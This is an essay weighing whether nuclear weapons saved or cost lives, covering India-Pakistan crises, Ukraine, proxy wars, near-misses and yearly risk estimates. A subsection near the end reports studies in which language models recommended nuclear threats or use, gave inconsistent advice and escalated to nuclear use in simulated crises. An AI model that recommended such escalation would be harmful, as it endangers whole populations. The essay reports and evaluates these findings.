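In 2001–02, close to a million Indian and Pakistani soldiers faced each other along the border. India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said officials were fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten nuclear use if India crossed it. India suffered 798 casualties from the mobilisation, although no war broke out.

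From 2016 India was more willing to strike. After Uri it sent five teams across the line for a few hours, then told Pakistan that the operation was over. Pakistan denied that any raid had taken place, so its government had no need to retaliate. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site outside Kashmir for the first time since 1971. Pakistan responded the next day and captured an Indian pilot, whom it soon released. According to *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (Yusuf and Zeb, 2026), Pakistan had decided to drop its weapons about 500 yards from military targets to show that it could have hit them. Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, so he had a reason to stress its restraint.

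The fighting in May 2025 went much further. On 7 May India hit nine sites that it linked to terrorism, including two in Pakistan's Punjab heartland, and Pakistan appears to have shot down several Indian aircraft. By 10 May India was firing at air bases across Pakistan. BusinessWorld reported that one of them, Nur Khan, is just over a mile from the body responsible for Pakistan's nuclear planning. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, Pakistan fired short-range ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, and both sides attacked with armed drones.

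Commentators disagree about how serious the May 2025 crisis was. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* calls it the most severe confrontation since 1971, while *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* (Kimball and Liang, 2025) compares it with Kargil. BASIC has a good case if severity is judged by how far the strikes reached and which weapons were used. But fewer than 200 people seem to have died in the four days of fighting, far fewer than at Kargil.

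India and Pakistan became bolder with conventional weapons but made fewer nuclear threats. In 1999 Pakistan's foreign secretary said his country would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal". In 2025, according to Indian and Pakistani analysts cited in Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty first century*, neither side made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. Pakistan did let it be known that its nuclear command authority would meet, but its defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said afterwards that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

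Sood argues that Pakistan has used its nuclear weapons as protection from retaliation for attacks short of open war. Yusuf and Zeb see its nuclear statements mainly as rhetoric meant to warn India and outside powers. Both could be right, because a nuclear arsenal can discourage an invasion even if nobody mentions it. But neither view explains why India has grown bolder, launching air strikes that challenged Pakistan's nuclear deterrent. Domestic politics was one cause, especially before the 2019 election. Precise missiles and drones probably mattered too, because they let India hit distant targets without sending pilots into Pakistani airspace.

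The insurgency in Kashmir has killed tens of thousands of people since 1989, many more than direct clashes between the Indian and Pakistani armies in the same period. Pakistan has supported some of the fighters, so the insurgency is the largest case in South Asia of violence that nuclear weapons could have shifted from open war to indirect war. But Pakistan also sent irregular fighters into Kashmir in 1947, before either country had nuclear weapons, and the insurgency grew out of local anger at Indian rule. Nuclear weapons are a poor explanation for why the insurgency began, though they may have made it safer for Pakistan to keep supporting the fighters.

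### Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the clearest recent example of nuclear weapons limiting who fights without preventing a war. Russia has thousands of nuclear weapons and Ukraine has none. Russian leaders have repeatedly warned that Western involvement could lead to nuclear war. The United States and its allies have sent weapons, money and intelligence, but not armies. In March 2022 President Joe Biden said that direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be the Third World War.

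It is harder to say how much the threats themselves mattered. In December 2021, before the invasion, Biden ruled out sending American troops to defend Ukraine, and Sood notes that Western governments had several reasons to stay out. Their publics had little desire for another war, and Ukraine was not an ally they had promised to defend. Western governments also gradually sent weapons they had at first refused to send, including tanks, fighter aircraft and long-range missiles, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. Some critics conclude that the threats were bluffs and that Western caution deprived Ukraine of a chance to win. Others think the caution may have prevented a much worse war.

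Russia's threats did not make Ukraine surrender either. In August 2024 Ukrainian troops even occupied part of Russia's Kursk region. Sood's explanation is that Ukraine was fighting for its existence and NATO was not.

Whether the bomb increased or reduced the violence depends on what would have happened without it. NATO would have been much stronger than Russia in a conventional war. Fear of fighting NATO might have deterred President Vladimir Putin from invading Ukraine, in which case nuclear weapons indirectly allowed the invasion. Or he might have invaded anyway, because he expected a quick victory, and NATO might then have joined the fighting, leading to a war across Europe. The 2021 decision not to send troops makes it less likely that NATO would have intervened in either case. But that decision was about a nuclear-armed Russia, so it is weak evidence of how NATO would have responded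 to a Russia without the bomb.

The Strategist's *Fighting a war in the nuclear shadow* argues that nuclear powers may have plenty of room to fight a limited war directly without using nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan have done so. But a war between NATO and Russia would involve far larger forces, and neither side has yet chosen to test the idea.

### Wars against countries without the bomb

Nuclear powers have continued to fight countries that have no nuclear weapons. By one widely used count, there were sixteen such wars between 1945 and 2010. Sometimes the country without nuclear weapons attacked. China sent its army against American troops in Korea in 1950, fourteen years before its first nuclear test. In other cases the nuclear power invaded a weaker country, as China did in Vietnam in 1979 and the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

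American policy in 2026 may show how an enemy's nuclear weapons affect the choice between proxy and direct war. The American Conservative's *Wars in Ukraine, Iran Undermine Nuclear Security* describes a proxy war against Russia in Ukraine and a direct war against Iran. The United States was willing to bomb Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not Russia. Iran's conventional forces are also much weaker than Russia's, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons.

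These wars show that nuclear weapons did not bring general peace, but they are poor evidence of displacement. Strong states attacked weak ones long before 1945, often to build empires. Displacement would mean that these attacks became more frequent because strong states could no longer fight each other. The Project Mars data, which include many colonial wars, are evidence against this, because conventional wars of all kinds began less often after 1950.

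Civil wars did become more common until 1992. But the end of the European empires created dozens of new states, many with weak governments and disputed borders, and this would probably have produced many civil wars even without nuclear weapons.

### Would the proxy wars have happened without the bomb?

In 2005, Bethany Lacina and Nils Petter Gleditsch published estimates of battle deaths that include soldiers and civilians who died in combat. Their estimates total about 4 million for four of the wars in which the superpowers backed opposite sides or fought each other's allies.

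| War | Battle deaths | Earlier conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | 1.25 million | Uprisings and border clashes from 1948 |
| Vietnam, 1955–75 | 2.1 million | War against French rule from 1946 |
| Afghanistan, 1978–2002 | 560,000 | Revolt against a new communist government |
| Angola, 1975–2002 | 160,000 | War against Portuguese rule from 1961 |

These totals leave out most deaths from hunger and disease, which in Angola far exceeded deaths in battle. But they also include some deaths from after the Cold War, because the wars in Afghanistan and Angola continued for years after the Soviet Union collapsed. The superpowers also did not cause every death in the wars they supplied.

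The best evidence that nuclear weapons encouraged a war comes from Korea. The North Korean leader Kim Il Sung had been asking Stalin since 1949 for permission to invade the South. According to a Soviet summary of their April 1950 talks, quoted by the historian Kathryn Weathersby, Stalin said that the Soviet bomb made the Americans less inclined to interfere. But he also pointed to the communist victory in China, and American combat troops had left South Korea in 1949. Kim wanted the war whether or not Stalin had a bomb, though he could hardly have fought it without Soviet arms.

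Once the Korean War started, both superpowers tried to limit it. Soviet pilots fought American pilots over North Korea, and both governments kept it secret. If neither had feared a nuclear war, they might have been less careful, and the fighting could have spread.

The war in Vietnam grew out of a struggle for independence that began before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons. But fear of a larger war shaped how the United States fought. President Lyndon Johnson bombed North Vietnam but did not invade it, partly because he worried that China would intervene. Not invading may have prolonged the war. However, China had driven American troops out of North Korea in 1950 without nuclear weapons of its own, so Johnson would have had reason to worry even if nuclear weapons had not existed.

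Nuclear weapons explain very little about the war in Angola, where three rival movements fought for control as Portugal withdrew in 1975. The Soviet Union and Cuba supported one movement, while the United States and South Africa helped its opponents. The United States stayed out of the fighting mainly because it had just lost in Vietnam, and Congress cut off even secret aid that winter.

Afghanistan is the strongest evidence that nuclear weapons pushed violence into indirect wars. After the Soviet army invaded in December 1979, American officials wanted to make the occupation as difficult as possible, but a direct attack on Soviet troops could have led to nuclear war. The United States instead armed Afghan rebels through Pakistan, at first mostly with Soviet-style weapons to hide its role. However, Afghans were already in revolt before the invasion, and an American army would have struggled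 to fight in a landlocked country beside the Soviet Union, so the United States might have armed the rebels in the same way even without nuclear weapons.

Great powers backed opposing sides in other countries' wars long before 1945. In the Spanish Civil War of 1936 to 1939, Germany and Italy helped one side, the Soviet Union helped the other, and hundreds of thousands of people died. States have many reasons besides fear of nuclear war to fight indirectly. It is cheaper than sending an army, easier to deny, and easier to stop. Fear of nuclear war may also discourage some indirect wars. Great powers seldom armed opposite sides in the same civil war between 1975 and 2015, perhaps because even that seemed risky.

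The bomb therefore probably caused only a small part of the 4 million deaths. Suppose, as a guess, that outside support doubled the deaths in these wars, and that a quarter of that support replaced direct conflict that nuclear weapons had made too dangerous. The bomb would then account for about 500,000 deaths (4 million × 0.5 × 0.25). If a third world war without nuclear weapons would have killed 50 million people, the bomb would have prevented as many deaths on average by reducing the chance of that war by one percentage point.

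However, a war in Europe would have killed mainly Europeans, Russians and Americans, whose governments controlled nuclear weapons or had allies that did, whereas the proxy wars killed mainly Koreans, Vietnamese, Afghans and Angolans. Even if nuclear weapons reduced total deaths, some of these people died in wars that were longer or deadlier because the superpowers were afraid to fight each other.

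## Does the risk of nuclear war cancel the benefit?

Nuclear weapons may have replaced fairly frequent wars between great powers with a small chance each year of a much worse one. The long absence of nuclear war doesn't show that this is a good trade, because decades could pass without one even if the risk were high enough to make the trade terrible. If a nuclear war does happen, the weapons will have shifted violence from several earlier wars to a single later one. The most detailed evidence about the likelihood of nuclear war comes from close calls.

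### The Cuban missile crisis of 1962

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Several of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites at once. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade instead, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

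An invasion of Cuba would have been far more dangerous than Kennedy knew. Besides the missiles, Soviet forces there had nearly 100 smaller nuclear weapons. They also had more than 40,000 troops, about four times as many as American intelligence had estimated.

The worst day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow and killed its pilot, but Kennedy decided not to retaliate. The same day, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 and, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo, dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained this signal to Moscow, but the crew had apparently never received the message.

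Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said about forty years later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his men to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. In his 1997 account, Arkhipov placed the main danger just after it surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead firing their guns and the captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack. In both accounts, a few tired men whom Moscow could not reach had to decide whether they were at war.

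Bunn (2026) reports in *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* that Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war had been one in three. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, who had attended the same meetings, later put it at no more than about one in 100.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm because he reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radar also showed no missiles. Investigators later found that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the flames of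 rockets.

Petrov could not have launched anything himself. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single source of information. Russia had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since his superiors could also have waited for radar confirmation. But Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, thought Soviet leaders would probably have retaliated if officers had told them an attack was under way and given them only minutes to decide. Relations were also unusually bad, because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

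### Ukraine in 2022

Stallard (2026) reports in *The new nuclear terror* that American intelligence indicated in the autumn of 2022 that President Putin was considering a nuclear strike in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops had broken through near Kharkiv and were approaching Kherson. The CIA reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if the Russian rout continued. Bunn instead describes the condition as a Ukrainian counteroffensive that threatened Crimea.

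Either way, the estimate applied only if such a collapse happened. If officials saw a one-in-five chance of a collapse, and no risk of a nuclear strike without one, they would have put the overall chance of a strike at 10%. A strike would not necessarily have led to a nuclear war between Russia and the United States.

The head of the CIA flew to Ankara to warn his Russian counterpart, and the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called Russia's defence minister twice. China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats. In November the Russian army withdrew from Kherson in fairly good order, so the collapse Washington had worried about didn't happen. The warnings may have deterred Putin, or he may never have come close to using a nuclear weapon.

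### Was it luck?

The American political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that large organisations cannot prevent every accident, and that extra safeguards can cause new ones. In one of his examples, from the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the take-off signal instead, and pilots prepared to launch fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

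Benoît Pelopidas, a French scholar of nuclear history, says we should credit luck for an escape that did not depend on anyone's control of the weapons. He also points out that several nuclear states have released very few records, so there have probably been more close calls than we know of.

Waltz thought the crises showed that deterrence works, because leaders became more careful as the danger grew. Mueller has long argued that people exaggerate the danger, since neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev wanted a war and both were looking for a way out. The handling of false alarms also gives this view some support. In 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into them. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

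Waltz is more convincing about leaders, and Sagan about the people and machines that leaders are supposed to control. Kennedy's caution did not restrain the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59. But Arkhipov was probably not the only officer who would have held back. Three other Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and none of them fired, although the Americans forced two of them to surface as well.

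A large number of close calls can be evidence that each was less dangerous than it seemed. Suppose there have been 20 since 1949. If each had a 10% chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was about 12% (0.9^20). If each had a 1% chance, it was about 82%, which still leaves an 18% chance of nuclear war. Discovering another close call should therefore make us worry more about how often they happen, but somewhat less about how dangerous each one is.

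### What a small yearly risk adds up to

If the risk of nuclear war is r each year, the chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

The table applies this to the next century and to the 77 years from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 to 2026.

| Yearly risk | Chance of nuclear war within a century | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 93% |
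| 1% | 63% | 46% |
| 5% | 99% | 2% |

The record is good evidence against a risk of 5% a year, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 1%. Someone who thought those two equally likely in 1949 should now think 0.1% about twice as likely as 1% (93 ÷ 46). The difference matters because a 1% annual risk makes nuclear war more likely than not within a century, while a 0.1% risk leaves it unlikely.

Survivorship bias would affect this calculation if a nuclear war killed nearly everyone, because almost no one would be left to do the calculation afterward. But a war that killed 500 million people today would leave more than seven billion survivors who could still do it.

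A constant yearly risk is also a simplification, because most of the danger probably comes in a few weeks of crisis. If Kennedy was right about 1962, the risk from that crisis alone averages about 0.4% a year over the 77 years, even if every other year was safe. If Bundy was right, it averages only about 0.01%.

### How researchers estimate the risk

Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, estimated in 2008 that the yearly risk of a full nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis was between 0.02% and 0.5%. He multiplied the frequency of events that could set off such a crisis by the chances that one becomes a crisis, that someone then uses a nuclear weapon, and that this leads to full-scale war. The method shows where a safeguard would help. But no crisis has reached the last two steps, so the chances he gave them were informed guesses.

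Other researchers ask people to forecast the risk. In the survey behind the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, nuclear experts gave a median 5% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 1%. Spread evenly over about 21 years, these are yearly risks of roughly 0.24% and 0.05%.

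The survey described in Open Nuclear Network (2024) had 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. They answered one set of questions about how a nuclear war might start and, a month later, another about policies to prevent it. The median participant spent nine hours on the questions and wrote around 4,200 words of explanation.

Neither group's estimate is easy to check. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions usually settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting nuclear wars. Experts know more about the weapons, but people who worry about nuclear war are more likely to make a career of studying it. Both groups thought carefully and still differed by a factor of five, so both figures are rough.

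Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, combined historical evidence, expert opinion and forecasts. This protects against a mistake in any single source, but the three are not independent, because experts and forecasters also start from the historical evidence.

The best-known measure of nuclear danger, the Doomsday Clock of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, expresses the judgment of the people who set it. The Carnegie Corporation of New York reports that it stands at 85 seconds to midnight in 2026, the closest ever. That figure is not an estimate of probability, and nobody can convert it into a yearly risk.

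### Has the risk grown by 2026?

The New START treaty, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear weapons each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier but continued to respect the limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. Russia then offered to respect them for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States never formally answered. President Donald Trump said he wanted a better deal. The two largest arsenals now have no caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026).

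*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world's usable stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads during 2025, to roughly 9,745. Part of that increase came from a new assessment of Russia's forces, not from new weapons. Including retired warheads, the total is 12,187. That total is still falling as Russia and the United States dismantle old warheads, and it is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, mostly Russian and American, are on high alert. These are the most dangerous in a false alarm like Petrov's, because leaders could launch them within minutes.

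The end of the treaty stopped the official declarations that told both sides and the public how many weapons each had deployed. In the bargaining model, this adds private information, and governments unsure of each other's forces may build more weapons in case they have underestimated the other side. The end of the treaty does not by itself make anyone more likely to attack.

China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country. Even if it passes 1,000 by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has now, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless describes the three countries as nuclear peers and casts doubt on whether arms control designed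 for two superpowers can work for them.

Limits on nuclear weapons are harder to agree among three countries than between two, partly because of arithmetic. Two rivals can agree to have equal numbers. But suppose the United States wants as many weapons as Russia and China combined, in case they cooperate, and Russia wants as many as the United States and China combined. Both can get what they want only if China has none. This would matter less if Waltz was right that small arsenals are enough to deter an attack, but governments have rarely acted as if he was. An agreement among these three countries would also leave out other nuclear rivals, such as India and Pakistan, which fought in 2025.

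On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated the sentence Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limiting weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball objects in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the three countries, along with Britain and France, have held a nuclear dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. All five had also endorsed the 1985 sentence in January 2022, shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine.

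Still, better communication may help. Participants in the Belfer Center survey thought the most promising of its policies was a system for several countries to communicate in a crisis, ahead of a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Such a system would extend the idea of the Moscow–Washington hotline to more than two rivals.

#### AI in warning and command

Nuclear states already use AI in their command systems, but Kristensen and Korda say that analysts assume it mostly has support roles, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear states have said humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions by interpreting warnings or drafting options. Jensen and colleagues gave eight language models invented crises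 and asked what a nuclear state should do. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in between 8% and 23% of their answers, though no model recommended using them in more than 1.9%. When the researchers asked each question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. Advice that inconsistent would be dangerous even if it was cautious on average.

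Models escalated much further when they played against each other. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated crises in which three models acted as rival leaders. Each model reached at least the level of tactical nuclear use in most of its games, and none chose a concession. Only one model deliberately started an all-out nuclear war, and only once. Two other games reached that level because the simulation represented accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more violent one. The models were playing games with winners and losers and had nothing real to lose, so these rates are weak evidence of how often a government would use nuclear weapons. They are stronger evidence against assuming that a model will advise restraint.

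### Comparing the expected deaths

If the yearly risk of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people is 0.1%, the expected death toll averages 500,000 a year (0.001 × 500 million), more than the number of people murdered worldwide in 2021. In nearly every year, the actual death toll from nuclear war would be zero.

The number of deaths a nuclear war would cause is almost as uncertain as the risk of one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) writes that hundreds of millions of lives could depend on preventing escalation in a war between nuclear states. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between Russia and the United States could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Other scientists think much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

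| Yearly risk | If a war kills 100 million | If a war kills 500 million | If a war kills 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 a year | 50,000 a year | 500,000 a year |
| 0.1% | 100,000 a year | 500,000 a year | 5 million a year |
| 1% | 1 million a year | 5 million a year | 50 million a year |

The benefit of nuclear weapons is the lives they save by preventing wars. If another world war would have killed 50 million people, as the last one did, the weapons would have to prevent one every century to save 500,000 lives a year. In Clauset's model, a war as deadly as the Second World War happens about once in 161 years. If nuclear weapons prevented all such wars and had no other effect, they would save about 310,000 lives a year (50 million ÷ 161).

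The forecasts in the Belfer Center survey fall on opposite sides of that figure. If every nuclear catastrophe killed 500 million people, the experts' estimate would mean about 1.2 million deaths a year and the superforecasters' about 240,000. Nuclear weapons would then kill far more people than they save by the experts' estimate, but slightly fewer by the superforecasters'. The survey counted any event that killed at least 10 million people, so the average number of deaths per year could be lower, or higher if famine followed.

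Other reasonable assumptions change the benefit just as much. The Second World War killed about 2% of the people then alive, and the same share today would be about 175 million. Preventing a war of that size once every 350 years would be enough to save an average of 500,000 lives a year. But if Mueller is right that another world war was very unlikely even without nuclear weapons, the weapons have saved few lives and almost any risk of nuclear war is too high.

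An average also counts one war that kills 500 million people as no worse than ten that kill 50 million each. Europe and Japan recovered from the Second World War partly because the United States was largely undamaged and could help them. After a large nuclear war there might be no such country, so survivors could suffer for much longer. Anyone who gives weight to this longer suffering should want the benefit to be clearly larger than the expected deaths, and on present evidence it is not clearly larger.

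Governments could also shrink their arsenals without eliminating them. If that reduced the deaths in a nuclear war from 500 million to 100 million, the average at a 0.1% annual risk would fall from 500,000 deaths a year to 100,000. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, though he called deep cuts hard. Ten would be easier to destroy in a surprise attack than several hundred, so cutting that far could make war more likely.

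Better protection against false alarms does not have this drawback. Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" depends on a rival fearing that a crisis could get out of control. A false alarm outside a crisis, such as when a satellite registers sunlight as missiles, adds to the risk of war without deterring anyone.
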